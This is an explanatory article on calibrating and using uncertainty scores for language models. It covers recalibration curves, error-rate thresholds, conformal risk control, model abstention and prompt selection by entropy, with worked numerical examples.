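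Isotonic fitting assumes only that the success rate never rises as entropy rises. Suppose a developer has 50 labelled answers at each of four entropies:

| Entropy (nats) | Correct out of 50 | Success rate | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.33 | 34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The two middle rates are in the wrong order, so the program merges them into 71 out of 100. The fit can follow a curve of almost any shape, but merging gives different scores the same probability. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), isotonic fitting reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while logistic fitting kept them all.

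Temperature scaling is a simpler method that adjusts only one number. It can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, which is a serious limit for a model that gives high confidence to answers that are usually wrong. For Gemma3-1B on a set of science questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and logistic fitting lowered it to 0.030.

Logistic fitting leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the fitted curve gives more confident answers a higher probability of success, because the answers then stay in the same order. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034, while the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

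### How many labelled answers does it take?

A few dozen labelled answers can remove much of the error. Ma, Schell and colleagues found substantial improvements with 50. Harder question sets needed fewer, because a random sample of answers to them contains more failures. If a model is right 96% of the time, 50 answers include about two failures, which is too few to show how the failure rate changes with the score.

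More flexible recalibration methods need more labeled examples. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many examples of each kind of question each method needed to cut the calibration error by at least 35%. Temperature scaling needed 10, logistic fitting 20 and isotonic fitting 80. With 320 examples, logistic fitting reached an error of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

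Checking the result also requires labeled answers that weren't used in the fitting. If 50 test answers fall evenly into five bins and the success rate in one bin is 70%, that rate has a margin of error of about ±28 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal gross overconfidence but can't confirm that answers given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time.

### Why the fit may not carry over

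A fitted curve shows how often answers with a given score succeeded on one task, with one prompt and one model. If any of these changes, the same score can correspond to a different success rate. Ma, Schell and colleagues tested this by fitting isotonic curves to the average probability of the answer tokens and applying them elsewhere. Positive numbers in the table mean that the transferred curve gave a worse ECE than no adjustment.

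| Fitted on | Applied to | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | −0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +0.189 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | −0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | +0.242 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +0.458 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | −0.185 |
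| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | −0.527 |

A curve fitted on GSMHard lowers confidence far too much on GSM8K, because Llama-3.1-8B was right on only 35% of GSMHard but 82% of GSM8K. A curve fitted on GSM8K makes only a small correction for overconfidence on GSMHard, but that is better than none. Using a curve fitted on a different model is riskier. One such curve raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to about 0.62.

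The curve can also become inaccurate when only the mix of requests changes. Suppose answers with zero entropy are right 95% of the time on questions about dates and 70% of the time on questions about law. With equal numbers of each, the fitted probability is 82.5%. If nearly all new requests are about law, the curve still gives 82.5% for zero-entropy answers, but the share that are right falls towards 70%.

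Rewording a prompt may have a similar effect. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model can give very different distributions of answers to questions that mean the same thing, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The entropy can therefore change with the wording alone. They found that sampling across several paraphrases improved what they call calibration, but they measured it by AUROC, which measures how well scores rank answers. Their result supports paraphrasing for ranking answers, but doesn't show whether a fitted curve still holds when the wording changes.

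A predictor can rank answers well on a new model but give inaccurate probabilities. When Hayes and colleagues applied Pinocchio to four open models it hadn't been trained on, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83, but its ECE rose to between 0.21 and 0.30. Refitting the curve that converts scores to probabilities on 100 labelled answers lowered the average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076 with logistic fitting and 0.058 with isotonic fitting. They advise first testing the predictor on labelled answers from the new setting. If it still ranks them well, refitting the curve is enough, but if the AUROC has fallen too, the predictor needs more training.

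## When should a system withhold an uncertain answer?

A system should withhold an answer when the expected harm from an error is greater than the harm from not answering. Selective prediction applies this rule by having the system answer only if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. The score doesn't have to be a probability, because a developer can measure how often answers below each threshold are wrong.

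### Risk and coverage

The developer labels a set of held-out responses as successes or failures and sorts them from least to most uncertain. At each threshold, the system accepts the responses up to some point in the list. Coverage is the share of responses it accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted responses. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Suppose 1,000 held-out responses include 200 errors. The table shows five points on the curve.

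| Responses answered | Errors | Coverage | Error rate | Error rate of the last 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 400 | 12 | 40% | 3% | 4% |
| 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 9% |
| 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 60% |

The threshold that keeps 600 of the 1,000 responses lowers the error rate from 20% to 5%, but it withholds 230 correct answers along with 170 errors. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) averages over many thresholds, while a working system uses only one, so an uncertainty measure with a good PRR can still perform poorly at the threshold the system uses.

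*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows that an entropy threshold can fail to meet a strict error target. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, no threshold on an entropy-based score brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly everything. Tied scores are one likely cause, because a threshold can't separate them. If 300 answers have a semantic entropy of zero and 36 of them are wrong, the strictest threshold that lets any answers through gives an error rate of 12%. Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a small classifier trained on the model's internal states and labelled answers, which usually lowered the error rate for the same share of questions answered. The four models they tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

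### Choosing a threshold from costs

If a correct answer costs nothing, the system should answer when

$$P(\text{error}) < \frac{\text{cost of withholding}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

Suppose an error costs \$50 and a person can review a request for \$5. Review then costs less than answering when the error rate is above 10%. In the table, the error rate is 9% in the third group of 200 responses and 25% in the fourth, so the system should answer the first 600 requests and send the other 200 for review. The total cost is \$3,500, compared with \$3,600 for answering 400 and \$5,000 for answering all 800.

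The average error rate would give the wrong threshold here. It is exactly 10% when the system returns 800 responses, but errors in the last 200 of those cost \$2,500, while reviewing all 200 would cost only \$1,000.

If nobody is available to review requests and each refusal costs \$15 in lost business, the break-even rate rises to 30% and the system should answer 800 requests. If reviewers are available but get 4% of requests wrong, the expected cost of a review is \$5 + 0.04 × \$50, or \$7, and the break-even rate is 14%.

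### Promising an error rate

An error rate of 5% on 600 held-out answers doesn't show that the rate on future answers will be 5% or less. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which allows for chance. With *k* errors in *n* answers, the bound *U* is the error rate that satisfies

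$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

The upper bound *U* is the error rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be *δ*. For 30 errors in 600 answers and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 6.7%. To promise an error rate of at most 5%, a developer would have to limit the system to 400 answers, for which the bound is 4.8%.

This calculation assumes that the labels are right, that the held-out responses are independent draws from the same source as future requests, and that the developer chose the threshold without looking at those labels. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best breaks the last assumption, and the chosen threshold may have passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing *δ* by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, *δ* falls to 0.01 and the bound for 400 answers rises to 5.6%, so the developer can no longer promise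 5% at that threshold.

Two other solutions have smaller drawbacks. The developer can choose a threshold on one set of responses and calculate its bound on another, or test the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. Testing in a fixed order allows each test to use the full 0.05. In the example, the bounds are 4.5% for 200 answers, 4.8% for 400 and 6.7% for 600, so the developer can let the system give 400 answers.

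The bound also sets a minimum number of labelled answers. Even if every answer is correct, a developer needs 29 to promise an error rate of at most 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits an average loss. If the loss is 1 for each wrong answer the system gives and 0 otherwise, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

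where *n* counts all the labelled requests, including those the system declines, and *α* is the target. With a target of 4%, the example system can answer 600 responses, because 31/1,001 is 3.1%. The method needs no correction for trying many thresholds, but its promise is an average over possible sets of labelled requests, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that exceeds the target.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It also assumes that the loss is monotone, so a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any request.

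*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also points out that the guarantee limits the share of all requests that get a wrong answer. Users usually care about how many of the answers they receive are wrong. In the example, 3% of all requests get a wrong answer, but 5% of the answers given are wrong.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) explains why the method doesn't directly cover the error rate among the answers given. To keep that rate below 15%, Lin and Dong count each wrong answer as 0.85 and each correct one as −0.15, so the total is negative when the target is met. Withholding a correct answer then increases the loss, but the original method assumes that withholding an answer never does. Their adapted method guarantees the target only in the limit of a very large labelled set. The method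 in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) controls error among trusted outputs with a finite set, if the data are exchangeable.

Lin and Dong tested several rules on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using conversational questions (CoQA) and medical multiple-choice questions (MedMCQA). The table gives the range of results over the four combinations of model and dataset, for a target error rate of 15%. The last column shows the share of 100 random splits of the data in which the error rate on test answers exceeded the target.

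| Rule for choosing the threshold | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the most certain half | 50% | 15.6–19.1% | 68–93% |
| Loosest threshold within target on labelled data | 56–67% | 16.1–17.0% | 61–72% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 35–55% | 11.6–12.6% | 1–3% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 43–62% | 13.7–14.5% | 7–14% |

A threshold that only just meets the target on labelled data should miss it about half the time on new data, and picking the loosest such threshold makes a miss more likely. Using the bound is much safer but reduces coverage by 12 to 20 percentage points. Stricter targets reduce coverage much further. With a target of 5%, Lin and Dong's method answered only 10% to 12% of questions on average, and in 16% to 22% of splits no threshold qualified.

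### Did the promises hold when the data changed?

Salem and colleagues tested Clopper–Pearson thresholds on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions with an average error rate of 7.0%, compared with 12.6% when it answered everything.

Even when the labelled and test questions came from the same pool, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials for the three models, although the guaranteed maximum was 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, about 586. But the bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. Chance variation in the test questions probably contributed too.

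The error rate exceeded the target much more often when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set where half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. They had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect, but the figures were still 31% to 39% when they defined difficulty by another model's score.

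Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced the failure rate to 0% for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma. A stricter version, which also corrects for the number of groups, had no failures for Qwen in 500 trials, but its coverage fell from 85% to 48%. Both versions work only for groups the developer identified in advance.

Changing the prompt can be just as damaging. When a new prompt asked Qwen3-4B for step-by-step reasoning, the threshold set with the default prompt gave an error rate of 20.3%. Resetting the threshold using labelled answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Making the wording more formal had almost no effect. A developer therefore can't assume that a small change is safe, and should keep labelling a random sample of recent answers to check the error rate.

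### Models that decline by themselves

A model can also decline without an outside threshold, by writing that it doesn't know or asking for a missing detail. This can be more useful to the user, because the model can explain what is missing. But the developer can't adjust this behavior as precisely as a threshold, and has to measure the resulting error rate separately.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that the models should not answer definitively. A question might have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or personal opinion, or leave out information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

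Models declined anywhere from nearly all to nearly none of such questions, depending on the dataset. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Reasoning training made two models 24% less likely to decline on average, and their reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both kinds of model. The benchmark used a small model as its judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

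Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same weakness in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models declined to answer less reliably than people did, despite a warning in their prompt that information might be missing. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap, then continued reasoning. Training that penalised this extra reasoning improved their ability to decline by 14.7% on average.

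Commercial models did better on a narrower task. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (*SAGE-QA*, 2026) told models to answer from a passage or return an empty list if it contained no answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the questions labelled unanswerable, compared with 29% to 51% for open models without extra training. A judge model found that the passage supported more than 90% of the commercial models' answers to these questions. If the judge is right, most of their apparent failures come from debatable labels, and these models' real failure rate is about 1%.

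Training can also account for how bad an error is. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for success, *c* for declining and 0 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of success is above *c*. The earlier costs of \$50 for an error and \$5 for a review correspond to *c* = 0.9.

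Standard reinforcement learning with this reward sometimes produced a model that always declined. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model told to be careful (*c* = 0.8) gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems, down from 79.1% when told always to answer. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But it solved at most about 18% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. Setting *c* makes a model more cautious but doesn't guarantee an error rate.

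The model's caution extended to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, its F1 score for declining to answer was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard post-trained model of the same size.

### What to do instead of answering

What a system should do depends on why the answer is uncertain. *Why Don't You Know?* recommends looking up facts or declining when the model lacks knowledge, and asking the user when the question is ambiguous. When a question has several good answers, there is no clear reason to withhold one, and a threshold on disagreement would reject good responses. A developer can exempt these questions or give them a separate threshold.

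Retrieval helps only if the system finds the missing fact and uses it correctly, so the new answer needs its own check.

Models are still poor at asking for clarification. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that in a competition on multi-turn conversations, most models scored below 0.374 on underspecified questions, while large models scored 0.750 to 0.779 on answerable ones. Models often picked one plausible interpretation even when the prompt told them to ask. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) instead uses an outside detector, which monitors a model's internal states and triggers a question to the user. Task success came within 0.08 of what a detector with the true labels achieved, though the test conversations were artificial. Detectors trained on single questions failed on conversations, so developers need labelled examples from the setting where they will use the detector.

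Passing a request to a stronger model makes sense when the request is clear but the first model lacks the ability to answer it. The developer should test the stronger model on the requests whose answers were withheld, because they are harder than average. In the example, the first model was right on 80% of all requests but on only 57.5% of the 400 whose answers were withheld. The stronger model also needs its own threshold, since it may be confident but wrong on some of these requests.

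Human review is the last resort for requests where an error would have serious consequences, and reviewers' time may determine the threshold. If reviewers can handle only 200 of every 1,000 requests, the example system can't send them all 400 that it would otherwise withhold. It should send the 200 most uncertain, which account for 120 of the 200 errors. It must then either refuse the next 200 or answer them with an error rate of 25%.

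## Does lower uncertainty mean a better prompt?

A prompt that lowers uncertainty by supplying missing information is often better. But a bad prompt can also lower uncertainty by making the model give the same wrong answer every time. Mohanty hoped that uncertainty scores could tell developers when to stop rewriting a prompt, but this works only if the scores fall because the prompt is improving.

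### Why more information lowers uncertainty

In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026) support the hopeful view with their prompt-response concept model. In this model, the language model first works out the task from the prompt, which gives the prompt concept. It then settles on what the response should convey, which is the response concept, and finally puts that into words. If the prompt asks for an email to schedule a meeting next Wednesday at 14:00 in Room 301, the prompt concept is a meeting with that date, time and place, and the response concept is an email containing those details.

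Uncertainty about the response then has four sources.

| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt underspecification | The prompt doesn't name the room | Adding the missing detail |
| Model quality | The model sometimes writes a reply instead of an invitation | A better model |
| Task variability | The prompt asks for the result of a coin toss | Nothing |
| Semantic redundancy | The email can open with "Hi" or "Hello" | Asking for a fixed style |

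Only semantic redundancy leaves the meaning unchanged. A good conceptual measure should therefore ignore it, while a structural measure includes all four sources.

The central result is an upper limit on the entropy of the response:

$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Z_x \mid X) + H(g(Z_x) \mid Z_x) + H(Y \mid Z_y)$$

Here *X* is the prompt, *Z*ₓ the prompt concept, *g* the step from the prompt concept to the response concept, *Z*ᵧ the response concept and *Y* the response. The first term mainly covers underspecification, the second covers model quality, and the third covers both task variability and redundancy. Suppose the prompt doesn't name the room, the model picks evenly among four rooms, and it can word each email in eight equally likely ways. The choice of room adds 2 bits of entropy and the wording adds 3. (A bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats.) Naming the room in the prompt lowers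 the total from 5 bits to 3.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the first term falls as the prompt contains more information about the task, and that the entropy of the response falls too. The part due to model quality disappears only if the language model has learned all three steps perfectly, which no real model has. The proof also doesn't cover correctness, and they acknowledge that a model can understand a prompt and still confidently give the wrong response.

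One experiment tested whether accuracy improves as uncertainty falls, using 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical set and 100 from a science set. The researchers replaced a growing share of the tokens in each question's context with spaces and drew 100 responses at a temperature of 1. For all six models, accuracy fell and entropy rose as more tokens were replaced. In other experiments, adding irrelevant sentences to a prompt or fitting more subtasks into a prompt of the same length also raised uncertainty.

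These results are a good reason to add missing facts to a prompt. They are weaker evidence for choosing between two complete prompts by their entropy, because deleting half a medical question is bound to lower both accuracy and certainty. Developers more often compare prompts that contain the same facts but give different instructions.

More detailed instructions don't always narrow the output either. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that more complex prompts usually reduced the number of plausible continuations when models wrote news. On a task called Cognac, more complex prompts could increase that number, possibly because the instructions included negations.

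A useful fact can also raise uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to flu and 10% to malaria for a patient with a fever. If the prompt adds that the patient has just visited a region with malaria, the model may split its probability evenly between the two, which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The second prompt is better despite its higher entropy.

### A prompt with no uncertainty and 50% accuracy

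In a yes-or-no task where "yes" and "no" are each correct for half the questions, a prompt that makes the model always say "yes" has zero entropy and 50% accuracy. A prompt that makes the model right 90% of the time, with 90% confidence in each answer, has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Choosing the prompt with lower entropy would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

Mutual information corrects this mistake by also checking whether the answer depends on the input. It is

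$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where *X* is now the input that the developer inserts into the prompt and *Y* is the answer. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average entropy of the answers to individual inputs. *H*(*Y*) is the entropy after averaging the answer probabilities over all inputs, so it is high when the model uses every answer about equally often. The table applies the formula to five prompts, assuming that any errors fall evenly on the two answers.

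| What the model does | Accuracy | *H*(*Y*) | *H*(*Y* \| *X*) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with 90% confidence | 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Answers with 99% confidence | 80% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Reverses the answers, with 90% confidence | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Says "yes" to long inputs and "no" to short ones | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

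Mutual information ranks the first two prompts correctly but fails on the other three. It scores the overconfident prompt above the more accurate one, and it can't detect reversed answers. Assuming half the inputs are long, it gives the highest score to a prompt that sorts them by length, which is unrelated to the task.

Mutual information can also rank a worse prompt higher when the task is unbalanced. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", a prompt that is always right and certain has a mutual information of only 0.47 bits, while the prompt that sorts by length still scores 1 bit.

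### Choosing prompts without labels

Researchers first tested these ideas on classification tasks, where the entropy over a short list of labels is easy to calculate. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied prompts that contain a few solved examples. Changing only the order of four examples could lower a model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from over 85% to about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often.

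Lu and colleagues therefore looked for orders with higher entropy. To compute their main score, global entropy, they counted how often the model predicted each label over a set of inputs and took the entropy of those shares. Their second score, local entropy, is the average entropy of the individual predictions. They preferred high values here too, because confidence on every input can be a sign of poor calibration. On film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 averaged 66.8% accuracy over all orders, 76.7% with orders chosen by local entropy and 81.8% with those chosen by global entropy. But the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.9% over all orders and 93.8% with those chosen by local entropy. *LAMPO* (2024) later found that choosing orders by global entropy generally gave better results than ordinary prompts with examples.

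In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) chose prompts by mutual information, which rewards low local entropy. They wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets and tested them on 500 inputs per dataset. On GPT-3, the chosen template's accuracy was on average 90% of the way from the templates' mean accuracy to that of the best template, and the method chose the best template on three of the eight datasets. It did poorly on two datasets where hardly any template beat chance. In such cases, a developer may need a different model.

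They expected mutual information to work partly because they thought GPT-3 was well calibrated. That argument is weaker for today's post-trained models, which are often overconfident.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, measured the perplexity of the prompt itself, including the input but not the answer. They reasoned that a model should work better with wording that resembles its training text. With OPT-175B, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 on one set of news articles, where prompts with lower perplexity tended to do better, but 0.14 on film reviews. On average, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity scored 1.8 points higher in accuracy than handwritten prompts with OPT and 2.3 points higher with Bloom, another large model. On single tasks, the difference ranged from a gain of 10.2 points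 to a loss of 12.5. That loss came on the news articles with Bloom, even though lower perplexity went with higher accuracy across all the prompts for that task.

### What a common test found

These studies used different tasks and prompts, so Yang, Kim and colleagues compared the studies' methods on the same 13 datasets, with 100 prompts each, in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023). They scored the chosen prompts by F1, averaged over the labels. The prompts with the lowest perplexity or the highest local entropy did no better than the average prompt.

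Global entropy did best overall among the existing methods, reaching 88% of the best prompt's F1 score. It did well on sets with balanced labels but poorly on unbalanced ones, where mutual information did best. Choosing the lowest-entropy prompt separately for each input also worked well on balanced sets, but it requires running every prompt on every input. A version of mutual information with features added from the other methods reached 95%.

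Yang and colleagues then found a simple correction for models that favour one answer. They divide each answer's probability by its average over all inputs:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')}$$

where *N* is the number of inputs. Suppose a prompt gives "yes" an average probability of 0.75, and the model gives it 0.60 for a particular input. The corrected scores are 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "yes" and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

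The correction also handles the prompt that always produces "yes". Its probabilities for each input equal the averages, so both answers get a score of 1 and a rescaled probability of 0.5. Its entropy therefore rises from nearly zero to the maximum. With this correction, choosing the prompt with the lowest average entropy and choosing by mutual information were among the best methods. Mutual information had an F1 score of 0.676, almost equal to the 0.680 of the best prompts without the correction.

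Low entropy can therefore be a good sign once a developer has ruled out a bias towards one answer. But Yang and colleagues excluded heavily unbalanced datasets and those where every prompt did worse than chance, where entropy is most likely to be misleading. The models they used, like those used by Lu, Sorensen and Gonen, date from 2022 or earlier.

More recently, *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) addresses the same concern about common answers by adjusting first-token uncertainty for how common each label is. Ordinary measures can't distinguish justified uncertainty on rare cases from overconfidence on common ones.

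### Diversity and stability are not correctness

Automatic prompt optimisers need a score to guide their search. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Prompt Optimization*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2024) tested whether uncertainty measures could provide one, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math and yes-or-no reasoning questions. For each question, a program built a tree of reasoning paths by repeatedly rephrasing the input and sampling responses. At every point in the tree, Guo and colleagues compared four measures, three based on token probabilities and one on stated confidence, with the answers at the ends of the paths below that point.

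The measures mostly tracked how diverse the answers were. They had zero or negative correlation with "correctness uncertainty", which is the entropy of the split between right and wrong answers.

The benchmark shows that the measures follow diversity, but not that they are useless for finding accurate prompts, because it compares them with correctness uncertainty rather than the error rate. Correctness uncertainty is highest when half the answers are right, and it is 0.47 bits whether 10% or 90% are right. For three questions with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, a measure that tracked the error rates perfectly would have zero correlation with correctness uncertainty.

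Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose measuring stability instead. Just before a model calculates the raw scores for the next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the hidden state could shift before the token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount *ε*:

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2}}$$

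Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, *w*ᵢ is the list of output weights the model uses to score it, and *μ* is the probability-weighted average of those lists. A larger bound means the probabilities are more stable.

If only two tokens are possible, raising the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound 2.8 times as large, so confidence and stability rise together. But the bound is also large when probability is spread over many tokens. If all the tokens are equally likely and equally far from the average, going from 2 tokens to 100 makes the bound about seven times as large. Because these tokens are tied, a small shift could still change which one is most likely.

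In experiments on 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens that shared the probability. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, that correlation was only 0.08, and the bound rose instead with the top token's lead (0.62). Liu and colleagues report that better prompts tend to have higher bounds, but a developer would still have to check whether a high bound comes from a confident prediction or a nearly even one. Calculating the bound also requires access to the model's internals.

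### Equivalent wordings can give different answers

Even a reliable measure can mislead if a developer tests only one wording. Suppose a developer asks a model in two ways who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, and the model always names Henry Campbell-Bannerman in reply to one wording and H. H. Asquith in reply to the other. The responses to each wording have an entropy of zero, but combining equal numbers of both gives an entropy of 1 bit. Zero entropy on one wording therefore doesn't show that the model is certain about the question.

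Cox and colleagues separate these effects by computing an embedding of each response and measuring the variance. The total variance is the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' averages:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

The prompt sensitivity ratio is the share of the total that comes from *U*_between. Suppose the two answers have embeddings of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first wording always gives the first answer and the second wording gives each answer half the time, the variance within wordings is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0.125, so the ratio is one third. In the Balfour example, all the variance is between wordings, so the ratio is 1.

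Spreading samples over paraphrases makes the uncertainty score reflect more than one wording without using more responses to the question. Cox and colleagues reported a higher AUROC when they replaced six responses to one wording with one response to each of six paraphrases, on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. Accuracy didn't fall, although generating the paraphrases takes extra work. Calculating the sensitivity ratio requires at least two responses per wording, because a single response provides no variance within a wording.

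A developer comparing prompt templates can paraphrase the inputs and leave the templates unchanged. This shows whether a template's uncertainty stays low when users phrase the same request differently.

### When variety is wanted

A low-uncertainty prompt may be worse for a task such as brainstorming, where ten versions of one idea are less useful than ten different ideas. In *Generation space size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) argue that the spread of a model's responses should match the range of good answers. For example, "Name a land animal" should produce more variety than "What is the fastest land animal?"

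They used 9,300 pairs of prompts to test whether measures detect such differences. In each pair, one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other. For instance, "Write a Python program" allows more than "Write a Python program for converting CSV to JSON". A measure is right about a pair if it gives the broader prompt the higher score, so guessing is right half the time. The table averages the results for five post-trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

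| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| EigenScore, with a separate embedding model | 65% |
| EigenScore, averaged over the network's layers | 64% |
| Word overlap between responses | 59% |
| Semantic entropy | 52% |
| Perplexity | 50% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 50% |

The best version of EigenScore samples ten responses, computes their embeddings and measures how widely the embeddings spread in different directions. It needs only the text of the responses, so it works with commercial models too. It gave higher scores to prompts that needed clarification than to those that didn't, for all five models.

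Perplexity and length-normalised entropy were no better than guessing on average, so neither is a good guide to whether a prompt has made a request broader or narrower. But some of the errors may come from the models rather than the measures. If a model writes nearly the same poem whatever the prompt allows, an accurate measure will find little difference. The smallest Qwen3 model did better than the largest on seven of the eight measures tested, and Yu and colleagues link this to earlier findings that larger post-trained models are worse at producing random variety.

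### A fair test of two prompts

The direct way to compare two prompts is to measure how often each succeeds on the same labelled requests. The model, temperature and other settings should be the same for both. If the goal is variety, the developer should score sets of responses, for example by counting the different acceptable ideas in each set of ten.

A prompt's final score must come from requests that weren't used to write or choose it. *Order Matters* (2025) tries 128 orders of the same examples on a development set, then measures the most accurate one again on a test set. If all 128 prompts had a true success rate of 75% and their results on 100 requests varied independently, the best would score about 85% by luck.

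Because both prompts answer the same requests, only those on which one succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 150 of 200 test requests and prompt B on 160. Both succeed on 140, so A alone succeeds on 10 and B alone on 20. With *b* and *c* as these last two counts and *n* as the number of requests, the margin of error is approximately

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

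This gives B a 5-point lead with a margin of ±5.3 points, so the test can't quite establish that B is better. With the same rates on 400 requests, the margin would be ±3.8 points, which is smaller than the lead. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of 200 requests would widen the margin to about ±8 points, because it ignores how the two prompts compare on each request.

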